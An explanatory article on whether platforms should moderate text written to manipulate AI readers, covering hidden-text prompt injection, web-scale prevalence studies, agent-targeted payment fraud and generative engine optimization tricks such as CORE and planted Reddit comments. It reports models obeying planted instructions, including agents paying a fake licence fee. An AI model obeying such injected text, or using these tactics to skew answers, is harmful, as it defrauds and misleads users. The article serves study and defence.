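# Should platforms moderate content written to manipulate machine readers rather than humans?

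## How AI systems read web content, and what the dispute is about

Machine-directed content is text that someone places online chiefly to influence an AI system, whether or not people can see it. It appears in web pages, forum posts, PDFs, code packages and the technical messages that servers send with a page. Much of it is harmless. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, scanned these server messages for a security company and found that almost all of those addressed to AI systems just point them to another resource, such as a site guide written for software. Some writers practise generative engine optimization (GEO), shaping content so that AI answers mention, cite or recommend it. Others write defensive instructions to keep AI systems away from their content or limit what those systems do with it. A teacher who suspects cheating may plant a trap instruction, hidden text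 that makes an AI system reveal itself, for example by using an unusual phrase. Some people write text to take over an assistant working for somebody else.

Platforms, the services that carry, index or distribute other people's content, have to decide whether to moderate text written to manipulate AI systems. They have long moderated text that people read, but here the reader is a program, and anyone harmed as a result may never see the text.

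### One page, from server to model

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small experiment with a fake council page about bin collections. Saxton, who runs a system of AI agents at home, published the page briefly in September 2026. Visitors saw an annual subscription of £52, a price of £40 for a second bin, and the collection days for each half of the district. The page also contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it, five hidden from visitors and one in a visible note. One of the six told the assistant to report the subscription as free. The others asked it to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address and start another agent.

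When a browser or an AI tool requests a page, the server's reply begins with response headers, short labelled lines meant for software. Browsers act on these headers but do not display them. Site owners can also invent their own, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found some using headers with names such as X-AI and X-LLM to carry instructions. Andrews points out that a header reaches the model only if the fetching tool passes it along. Saxton's page did not use headers in this way.

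The page itself follows the headers and is written in HTML, which mixes the words with markup. HTML also holds text that visitors do not normally read, including developers' comments, alt text that describes images for people who cannot see them, metadata for link previews, and structured data for search engines. The page's styling rules (CSS) determine how the browser draws the rest, and an author can use them to hide a paragraph by switching off its display, shrinking it to a single pixel, colouring it white on a white background, moving it off the screen or covering it with something else. Non-printing characters can also carry a message. All of this counts as hidden text, meaning text that software reads but an ordinary visitor does not see.

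A browser combines markup and styling into a picture, but many AI tools skip that step. The documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that retrieves a page's full text, extracts the text of PDFs, and does not support sites that JavaScript builds in the browser. *EcoGEO* (2026), a study of AI search agents, gave its agents pages in Markdown, a lightly formatted plain text, because that closely matches what a model receives from a crawling tool. Saxton explains that an extractor keeps the words between HTML tags and ignores the styling, so it keeps white text and even paragraphs that no browser would display. It drops comments and alt text, which are part of the markup itself.

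| Where Saxton put the instruction | Could a visitor see it? | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
| Alt text of an image | Not normally | No |
| Block with its display switched off | No | Yes |
| White text on white | No | Yes |
| One-pixel element | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

The line about the free subscription was one of the four that got through. The model received two prices, while a resident looking at the page would have seen one.

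A different tool would have let through different parts of the page. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists three views of a page that agents use, often in combination: a screenshot, the raw HTML, and the accessibility tree, which is the browser's summary of the page for assistive software such as screen readers. Raw HTML would include Saxton's comment. A screenshot would show the visible note but not the white text. The accessibility tree normally includes alt text, but it would omit the one-pixel element because Saxton had marked it as hidden from screen readers. To know what an AI system will read on a page, a platform has to know which system it is and how it fetches the page.

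Plain text also destroys evidence. A model that receives HTML has at least some sign that a sentence sits in a block with its display switched off; after extraction the same sentence looks like the collection days above it. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the same pages in several forms, and the models followed planted instructions most often in plain text. (Part of the gap arose because long HTML inputs overflowed some models, but compact snapshots of the page, which rarely did, also beat plain text.)

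### Instructions and data in one stream

The extracted text reaches the model as part of a larger input. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this input as a combination of the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and whatever those tools have returned. Software joins these into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If a resident asks what the bin subscription costs, the sequence contains both that question and the whole council page, including the planted lines.

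In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in content that an AI system will read while working for someone else, hoping that the system obeys it. The attacker doesn't have to type anything to the model, as in direct prompt injection, and only has to write something that the model will later fetch. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023. Besides web pages, attackers can use the emails, shared documents and tool results that Microsoft lists in a July 2025 account of its defences, where it also notes that a plain text file is enough.

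The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads people. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts a likely next token from all the tokens before it, and the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page are all tokens. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application.

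Developers do label the input to modern chat models. Role tags mark one stretch as the user's message and another as material from a tool, and training teaches the models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activity to measure which role a model assigns to a passage. Text that sounded like a user's request registered as the user's even when its tag marked it as tool output. Whoever writes a web page controls its wording, though not the tag the developer adds. Microsoft also marks outside text with random delimiters or a special character between words, which it says makes a successful injection less likely but doesn't guarantee protection.

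Microsoft also observes that the only reason to put a text in front of a model is to influence what the model produces. The visible £52 and the hidden line about a free subscription are both there to influence the answer. A platform that accepts the £52 but objects to the hidden line needs a further reason, such as that the author hid the line, that it is false, that it gives an order, or that it works against the person asking.

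A model can also read a planted instruction without following it. Saxton asked the question about bins from a phone, through a run configured like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the answer gave the correct £52 and listed the four planted instructions as untrusted text. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none. The test covered only one page and one home system, and several of the instructions were blatant. Saxton does not rely on the result, and uses a separate program to stop any agent from writing, sending or running anything once it has read a web page.

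Milder text was more successful in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026). Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The printed page had five questions, but the file's extractable text included a sixth. Both assistants solved it, although they noticed something odd about the document. The extra problem changed the assistants' work even though it hardly resembled an attack.

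### Readers, platforms and authors

How much a planted line matters depends on what reads it. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for search and training, and a site owner can admit the search crawler but refuse the training one. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot*, a 2025 survey of such crawlers, also lists ChatGPT-User, the label for visits connected with a user's request. The line about the free subscription would be one sentence in a training crawler's enormous collection. A search assistant might repeat the wrong price to a resident. An agent, an AI system that can act as well as answer questions, could in principle send the configuration files. Screening tools that sort job applications or check uploads are also machine readers, and a platform may run one itself. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company, which hosts code for its customers, found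 scripts containing text meant to sway its own detection systems.

Platforms differ just as much. A search engine, a discussion forum, a web host, a code package registry and an academic paper server have different powers over the content they handle. Those powers depend largely on who controls the text.

Site owners control everything on their own pages, from headers to styling. They can even serve one version of a page to machines and another to people, a practice called cloaking. A host can take the site offline and a search engine can stop listing it, but neither normally edits its text. Khodayari and colleagues traced about four fifths of the planted instructions in their main web sample to site operators. The sample probably underrepresents what users post, because it came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that, as Google notes, skips sites behind a login.

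A forum controls its own pages, while commenters supply the words and whatever formatting the forum permits. If it permits no styling, commenters can't post white-on-white text. The forum can also delete one comment without removing the rest of the discussion. Job advertisements and marketplace listings fall between a forum comment and a page on the author's own site, because an outsider writes a whole entry on somebody else's site.

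Agents receive uploaded packages differently from web pages. Registries now distribute "skills", documents that teach an agent how to do a task. *When Skills Lie* (2026) explains that a person reviewing the formatted version of a skill does not see its HTML comments, while the agent receives the raw file with the comments and treats it as high-priority instructions. The comment that an extractor dropped from the bin page would therefore have reached the agent intact. Since the purpose of a skill is to instruct a machine, a registry cannot treat such instructions as suspicious in themselves. But it can inspect a package before anyone downloads it. ClawHub, a registry of agent skills, blocks releases that it judges malicious.

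The measures open to platforms, not all of which suit every platform, are these:

- Leave the content alone.
- Sanitize it: remove or mark hidden text before a machine reads the content, and leave the visible content in place.
- Label it, so that people or AI systems get a warning.
- Demote it: lower it in rankings or recommendations without deleting it.
- Refuse it at upload.
- Delete it, or drop it from the search index.
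- Suspend the account or site that published it.
- Report it to the AI developers whose systems it targets.

### Four answers

One view is that platforms should treat text written to manipulate machine readers like malware. A planted instruction is then an attack on a computer system, even though it is written in English, and a platform should block it on discovery, as it would a virus. The model for this view is the kind of case reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), in which the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to push AI agents into cryptocurrency payments. If Saxton's page had been real, a platform would remove it for soliciting commands and private files, even though the assistant ignored the requests.

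Others would treat it like spam. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, recalls that websites used white-on-white text to climb search rankings 25 years ago. Search engines already have rules against hidden text, and they usually penalize it by lowering a page's ranking or removing the page from the results. The bin page would rank lower because its hidden text was deceptive, whether or not that text contained instructions.

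A third position holds that AI developers should deal with the problem because the weakness lies in their products. David C advises developers to assume that a model can be confused and to restrict what it can do. He warns that filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can reword a message endlessly. His advice does not cover platforms, but it is consistent with leaving the bin page up and holding the assistant's maker responsible for what the assistant does.

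The last answer is to act only on a narrow class of text, such as text that its author hid from people and wrote to turn an AI system against its user. This rule would cover the concealed line about the free subscription, but not the defensive instruction, the teacher's trap or the joke. The visible note on Saxton's page is harder to classify because it was addressed to AI assistants, like the other lines, but anyone could read it.

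## How much content aimed at machines is on the web, and what it tries to do

Open attempts to give orders to AI systems are rare on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, and confirmed indirect prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. The pages were on 285 hosts (named servers, such as www.example.org) out of 24.8 million. The researchers call this a lower bound because they could find only the kinds of wording they had thought to look for.

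The researchers collected phrases from earlier research and reports of real attacks, such as orders to disregard previous instructions, and used synonyms to expand them into 3,963 search strings. A program searched for these strings in the headers and body of every page. Many matches were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, often in batches with the same wording and position, and kept only those that functioned as instructions to a machine. They kept fewer than half of the Common Crawl matches (12,075 of 27,860). The team accepted matches in response headers without this check because they thought such phrases were very unlikely to be there by accident.

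The study's headline total is higher, at 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra instances come from searching for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected servers. Those searches supplied 1,757 of the 2,042 hosts. They help describe such text but can't show how common it is, because they returned only servers that matched. A platform that wants to estimate a rate would need to use only the Common Crawl figures.

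The instances are also repetitive. If sentences that differ only in a word or a number are grouped into templates, 54 templates cover 95% of the instances. The most common, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, appears about once each on 1,018 hosts, which looks more like one server configuration copied many times than a thousand separate decisions. A single host has 541 copies of a notice declaring its pages the authoritative source on their subject, so removing the notice from that site's page template would lower the worldwide page count by several hundred.

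A more recent scan found even fewer attempts in response headers. Andrews read the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Only 30 of them attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Andrews's employer, Signals Corps, sells protection for AI agents, so it had no commercial reason to understate the numbers. Khodayari and colleagues had counted header injections on some 1,640 hosts, but their whole Common Crawl sample yielded only 285 hosts, so at least 1,355 must have come from the Censys and Shodan lookups. A week after the header scan, Signals Corps reported on llms.txt files, the site guides that some owners write for AI systems. It had read the responses of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

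Hidden injections are much more common in some collections of documents than on the web as a whole. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), a November study of the code host GitHub, cites earlier work that found them in about 1% of real résumés. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages, so a recruitment platform faces a different problem from a search engine. On GitHub, the study found that the most common use of hidden text addressed to AI was by projects directing their own agents.

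### Who puts it there, and whether people can see it

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the instances themselves, on 179 hosts, so only a web host or a search engine could moderate most of this text. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders contribute as whole entries, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. All 2,124 of those instances were on 25 hosts, so a couple of dozen job boards and marketplaces could deal with more than a sixth of the total. The remaining 1.8% were in user comments, with 220 instances scattered over 81 hosts.

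Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of such content among the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp increase beyond rank 100,000. Exceptions included job listings, web hosting and shopping, where some well-known sites also had raised rates.

About 87% of all the instances were invisible to an ordinary visitor, but the share of authors who set out to deceive people can't be inferred from this figure. Some 70% of the instances were in headers, comments, metadata or structured data, where text is hidden whatever the author intends. Another 2,703, or 18%, were in ordinary page elements hidden by styling or layout. Some of these may be innocent design choices, because the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility threshold, and pale grey text can still be legible below that. Only 236 instances were plainly visible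 when the team loaded the pages.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a very different split in March 2026. Visible plain text was the most common way of delivering an injection, at 37.8%. The results differ partly because Unit 42's list of delivery methods does not include response headers, as Andrews points out, while headers carried about half of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found. Unit 42 also used data from its own security monitoring instead of a public crawl. A rule that caught only hidden text would miss much of what Unit 42 saw.

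The text tends to stay up. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection. The figure was 77% at six months and 66% at twelve. These percentages describe the age of the text that was still online in October 2025, and can't show how much older text had already gone. The team's visibility check gives a glimpse of the turnover. By January 2026, about a third of the instances in ordinary page elements had disappeared, often because a listing had closed or a form had changed. (A few of those pages may have shown the researchers' automated browser something different, although the team reloaded them by hand to check.)

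### What the text asks for

To find out what the authors wanted, two researchers grouped instances with similar meanings and labelled each group by its apparent objective.

| Objective | Typical request | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption or degradation | Return random numbers, nonsense or endless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Do not train on this content or reuse personal details | 4,093 | 1,795 |
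| AI bot identification | Use a given word, or contact a given address, so that the bot gives itself away | 3,096 | 245 |
| Generic override | Drop the current task and do something else, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation manipulation | Praise, cite or recommend someone or something | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data exfiltration | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

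The instance counts add up to 20,249, more than the total of 15,387, because one instance can carry several labels. One published example combines disruption and data protection. It contains an instruction to return random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains on the site gives up their own intellectual property.

This overlap affects how to interpret the first row. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the host counts are possible only if at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts carry both labels. Both mainly target crawlers and scrapers. On many of these sites, the owner is probably using the nonsense order to spoil the data for uninvited collectors. A platform that treated all 8,894 instances as attacks on users would probably punish many owners for protecting their data. However, 157 of the instances are more dangerous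 because they contain commands of the kind that delete files or database tables.

Manipulation for gain is a much smaller group. Of these instances, 1,040 are meant to promote content or a product, 542 to force a citation, 502 to get a positive review and 48 to push a job candidate. Nearly all of the 542 are copies of the notice about authoritative pages, which appears on a single host. Only 13 instances are meant to steal information. Nine target the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, and four target secrets.

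Google found much the same mixture in a sweep of Common Crawl that it published in April 2026. Its team searched for known phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each passage looked out of place, and then reviewed the results by hand. (Most of the raw matches were educational material.) It sorted the rest as follows:

- Harmless pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone.
- Helpful guidance, in which a site's author asks for relevant context in any AI summary.
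- Search optimization, including one elaborate text that appeared to come from an automated marketing tool.
- Deterring AI agents, sometimes with a simple request to stay away. One site instead tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.
- Malicious text, aimed at stealing data or destroying files.

Google published no counts for these classes, but it ran the same scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious class grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without a starting number, nobody outside Google can tell whether that means dozens of new pages or thousands. A single reused template can account for hundreds of pages, so the rise could come from very few authors. Google takes the rise as a sign of growing interest, and expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets. Most of the malicious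 examples it saw looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

### Fraud and forced payments

Security companies looking for fraud have found some, mostly in single cases. Unit 42 described twelve prompt injections from live websites. Among them were instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, to buy a pair of running shoes, and to donate through the payment service Stripe. A script on a software site was written to sign the user up for a paid plan. A page impersonating a betting company had its instruction visible in the footer, where few visitors would look.

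The case closest to a platform's own work was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. They gave much the same instruction in different forms, so that at least one might get past a filter. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working ad reviewer.

Unit 42's statistics need careful reading. Irrelevant output made up 28.6% of the intents in its data, data destruction 14.2%, and attempts to get past AI moderation 9.5%. But Unit 42 grades severity by the instructions in a text, because it can rarely see whether they have worked. One of its "critical" cases is a page containing a command that would wipe the reader's machine, put there to scare off scrapers. The intention looks closer to that of the angry notices in the data protection row than to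 organized crime. As Khodayari and colleagues note, neither Unit 42 nor Google estimates how common injections are on the web as a whole.

Forcepoint, another security company, reported similar payment attempts in the same week as Google's sweep. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page that spelled out a complete PayPal transaction for any agent able to pay, and another that used its metadata to steer agents towards a Stripe donation link. Unit 42 had described a PayPal transfer and a Stripe donation request in page metadata a month earlier, so the two companies may have found some of the same pages, and adding their cases together could double-count them. A third text Forcepoint found seemed to be a test, spread widely to learn which systems would respond. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although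 Forcepoint thought the reuse of templates across domains hinted at organized tooling.

The two operations that Zscaler documented in July are closer to ordinary online crime. Mascellino reports that the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It contained instructions telling agents working on coding tasks that an error could be fixed only by buying a $3 licence key, with steps for paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The site was also designed to cheat human developers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing agents to treat the copy as authoritative and rank it first.

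A search engine has good reason to remove both sites whether or not any AI system reads them, because they are fraudulent and existing rules against scams and impersonation already cover them. The new element is that a person can lose money because of a page they never opened.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had collected work. They drew 100 different instructions, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarize those pages. Every model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

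| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Trial ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The snapshot is the fairest comparison with plain text because so many trials on HTML and raw responses ended in errors. Model size also affected the results. The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the instructions in five of 800 trials across all four forms and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their answers. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

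These results cover only one easy task, writing a summary. The models could not make payments or access files, so the trials could not show whether an agent would pay a fraudulent bill or delete anything. The sample also reflects what people had put online by October 2025, much of it crude. The low success rate of instructions to print random numbers is weak evidence that text tailored to a model's task would also fail.

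Zscaler's own test points in that direction. It ran an autonomous agent on 26 different models in a sandbox and sent it to the two fraudulent sites. Four of the models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, paid for the fake licence key. The demand was plausible because coding agents normally use documentation to fix errors. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the imitation of DeBank as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real site. The figure of four in 26 counts models rather than attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.6%. It does show that the summary trials are a poor guide to what happens when an agent can spend money.

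Whether a model follows instructions planted on a site can also depend on the user's request. Andrews put test instructions in response headers and gave three Claude models everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up. The models noticed the instructions and by default did not act on them. When the request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. The test was small, but such requests are common, for example when people ask an agent to follow a setup guide on a web page.

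### Where the counts cannot reach

Common Crawl skips sites behind a login, so the 1.8% share for user comments can't be used to estimate the share on LinkedIn, Facebook or X. Google says that injections occur on social media but has left them for a separate study. The scans also don't cover email or private documents, although an assistant that handles an inbox routinely reads text from strangers. A company that runs such a service would have to measure its own traffic.

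The archive can also miss cloaked content, because it holds only the version of a page that the site sent to Common Crawl. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server classified its visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Those sites could therefore send AI bots different content from what other visitors see, but this doesn't show that any of them do.

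The data is also limited by language. Google describes its archive as a crawl of the English-speaking web, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search strings may miss instructions in other languages. They also could not detect text inside images. Unit 42 found commands repeated in several languages, apparently so that an English-language filter would not stop them all, but this method made up only 2.1% of the persuasion methods in its data.

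The search method also affects what the scans find. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that replace the model's task. They report that 99% of the instances they found were attempts to do this, and conclude that authors rarely use subtle persuasion. But their search would miss a page that simply misstates a rival's prices, as well as many of the promotional prompts that some companies put behind share buttons. Zscaler's fake documentation, the only text discussed here that is known to have made several models pay, worked by telling a coding agent that it needed a licence.

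## Tactics for getting into AI answers, from ordinary editing to manipulation

A writer can steer an AI answer without giving the model instructions. Many businesses now try to influence these answers because an assistant that names three products leaves out every other seller. Their tactics range from writing clearer headings to planting instructions in an assistant's memory.

### How an answer engine chooses its sources

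*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term generative engine optimization, describes an answer engine as a search engine joined to one or more language models. One model turns the user's question into simpler search queries, and the search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each. A model then reads the top few pages, or summaries of them, and writes an answer with citations attached to individual sentences.

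Research agents search many times, but this may not protect them from a single bad page because their searches often lead back to the same places. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 different questions about household products.

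An author can therefore try to get a page retrieved, to make the model rely on it once retrieved, or to change what the assistant remembers between conversations. The main tactics are these, roughly from the most accepted to the most abusive:

| Tactic | Effect on the model | Who may be misled | Could a human reader notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer structure | Makes facts easier to find and quote | Nobody, if the facts are right | Yes, and it helps readers too |
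| Added statistics and quotations | Makes a page look better supported | The user, if they are invented | Yes, but checking them takes work |
| Summary written for machines | Puts the author's own account first | The user, if it differs from the page | Often not, if it sits in a separate file |
| "Best of" list by a company that ranks itself | Supplies a ready-made ranking | The user | On the page, yes; in the AI answer, less easily |
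| Bought mentions and planted comments | Makes praise look independent | The user and the forum's own readers | Rarely |
| Mass-produced pages | Raises the chance that one matches a query | The user | Perhaps across the whole site, seldom from one page |
| Hidden commands | Orders the model to favour something | The user and whoever runs the AI system | Not by looking at the page |
| Instructions planted in memory | Changes answers in later conversations | The person who clicked the link | Only by inspecting the link or the saved memories |

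### Editing a page so that a model quotes it

Aggarwal and colleagues took 1,000 test questions and the top five Google results for each. A language model rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, in one of nine ways. GPT-3.5 then answered the question using all five pages. The researchers mainly measured the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited the rewritten page, giving more weight to sentences near the top.

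An unedited page scored 19.3%, close to an equal one-fifth share. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim of "up to 40%". The score was 25.2% with added statistics, 24.7% with smoother prose and 24.6% with added citations. Stuffing the page with search keywords, an old tactic for ranking higher in search results, lowered the score to 17.7%.

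Smoother prose also helps human readers. Added statistics are less certain to help them, because a model told to supply numbers may make them up. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite adds an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots.

The researchers also rewrote all five pages at once. Adding citations then raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115% and cut the top page's by 30%. They saw this as good news for small businesses that can't compete in ordinary search.

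Later tests in *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) were less encouraging. They used about 1,900 queries in six areas, including retail products, video games, news and debates, to measure whether editing a page made the model cite it earlier. Of 54 combinations of method and area, only three showed a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics to pages on debate questions moved them down 0.8 places on average. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier.

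The most successful edit in Puerto and colleagues' test was a summary for machines, a short Markdown outline at the top of the page. It moved retail products up by 0.36 of a place on average. Simply putting a product first in the list that the model read moved it up by 2.77 places, so ordinary search ranking mattered far more. The outline's benefit also shrank as more competitors adopted it. (Its design imitated the llms.txt site guides, but those are separate files that an answer engine may never fetch, so the result can't be carried over to them.)

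Both experiments gave the edited page to the model. Most GEO tests do this, according to *SAGEO Arena* (2026), so they never check whether a search engine would still return the page after the edit. The 2023 results also lacked confidence intervals. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that intervals of 5 to 7 percentage points were common for a site's share of citations in OpenAI's SearchGPT. A site owner who compares a few answers before and after an edit can easily mistake random variation for success, and an agency can present that variation to clients as evidence that its edits worked.

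### Steering product recommendations

Text aimed at one ranking can have much larger effects than general polishing. Puerto and colleagues describe an early experiment, from 2024, in which Kumar and Lakkaraju promoted two of ten fictional coffee machines by adding computer-generated strings to their descriptions. Any shopper would recognize those strings as gibberish, but newer methods produce ordinary prose.

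In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested CORE, a method for raising a product's rank in AI answers, on Amazon search results in 15 product categories. They took the last of ten results, added text to its description and asked a model to rank all ten. A second model revised the added text after each attempt until the product rose. Without added text, the last product never reached the top five. With the best version of the text, it came first in 80% of trials on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok-3.

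Some of the added text imitated customer reviews, with openings such as "After buying this item, I compared it to alternatives and found". It scored almost as well as ordinary product text on a standard measure of fluency. No customer had written it, so a shopper could read all of it and still mistake its source.

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on current systems with real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each. The six products had identical specifications and almost identical prices. One page kept its original text, and five GEO methods, including CORE, produced the others. They then gave each system the six links, or the plain text in Claude's case, and asked for a ranking. If the wording made no difference, each page would come first about 17% of the time.

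| System | CORE page ranked first | Original page ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 76.3% | 2.5% |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 67.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 66.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (text only) | 2.6% | 44.9% |

If a shopper had asked ChatGPT to compare these pages, the wording would usually have decided the recommendation. But the test favoured CORE. Three of the researchers had helped to develop it, and they tuned its text on ChatGPT's rankings before the final test. The researchers also gave the systems the links, so the systems didn't have to find the pages. The results also depended on the order of the links. With equal prices and shuffled links, Gemini ranked the CORE page first for 82.5% of brands, but the figure fell below 30% in both of the fixed orders tested. Claude usually ranked the text that won elsewhere last, so a seller can't rely on one wording for every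 assistant.

The test also shows that "add statistics" can mean making up numbers. The method's instructions permit hypothetical data, and an automatic checker flagged all 80 pages written with it for numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". On ChatGPT these pages still ranked about two places above the originals on average. Publishing such numbers is false advertising, and a shop could find them by comparing the description with the specification sheet.

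### Self-made rankings and planted praise

An author can also simply publish the answer they want AI systems to give. In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain wrote a page on a personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". The page ranked Germain first and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, as Germain recounts in the Scientific American podcast episode *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain also wrote a page on traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, and when the podcast's host searched for the topic during the interview, the results named the officers Germain had invented.

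Nobody else had written about either subject, so the answer engines had nothing to compare the pages with. Competition made the trick harder, and Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos failed to take the title when she published a rival hot-dog ranking. Germain thinks the original claim had an advantage because several blogs had repeated it, as had the BBC article, even though it called the claim false.

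The answers later changed, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Google's new answer was that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating, and ChatGPT's was that the claim was unreliable. But these corrections followed international publicity, which a false ranking of accounting software is unlikely to receive.

Commercial versions are common if a figure that Germain quotes from an unnamed study is right. The study found that in about 44% of searches for the "best" of something, ChatGPT cited a company's blog post that ranked the company first. Among the examples Gizmodo lists from Germain's reporting, AI answers about Turkish hair transplant clinics and gold investment companies drew on promotional press releases, and another answer repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Anyone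 reading a company's blog can see that the company is praising itself, but an AI answer gives the ranking in the assistant's words, and Germain believes that few people check the link.

A company can conceal its role by getting the praise published elsewhere. It can pay for an article or have someone post as a satisfied customer, and doing this on several sites will create what looks to a model like independent agreement. Google's spam policies have covered attempts to manipulate its AI answers since May 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. But Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that honest publicists also try to get companies mentioned on the sites that AI tools read, and that nobody outside Google knows where it draws the line between the two.

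One planted comment may be enough to get a product or business into an AI answer. Zhang and colleagues found the public page that each of their agents retrieved most often on a topic and added about 13 words to its search snippet, promoting something fictional. One addition recommended Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. The agent's report listed it beside real restaurants as "highly recommended" and cited Reddit. Across all topics, the agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, 38% to 51% of their reports named the fictional item, or 22% to 37% of all reports. In a separate test with whole discussion threads, the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents read, but it still got into 30% to 53% of the reports whose agents had retrieved it.

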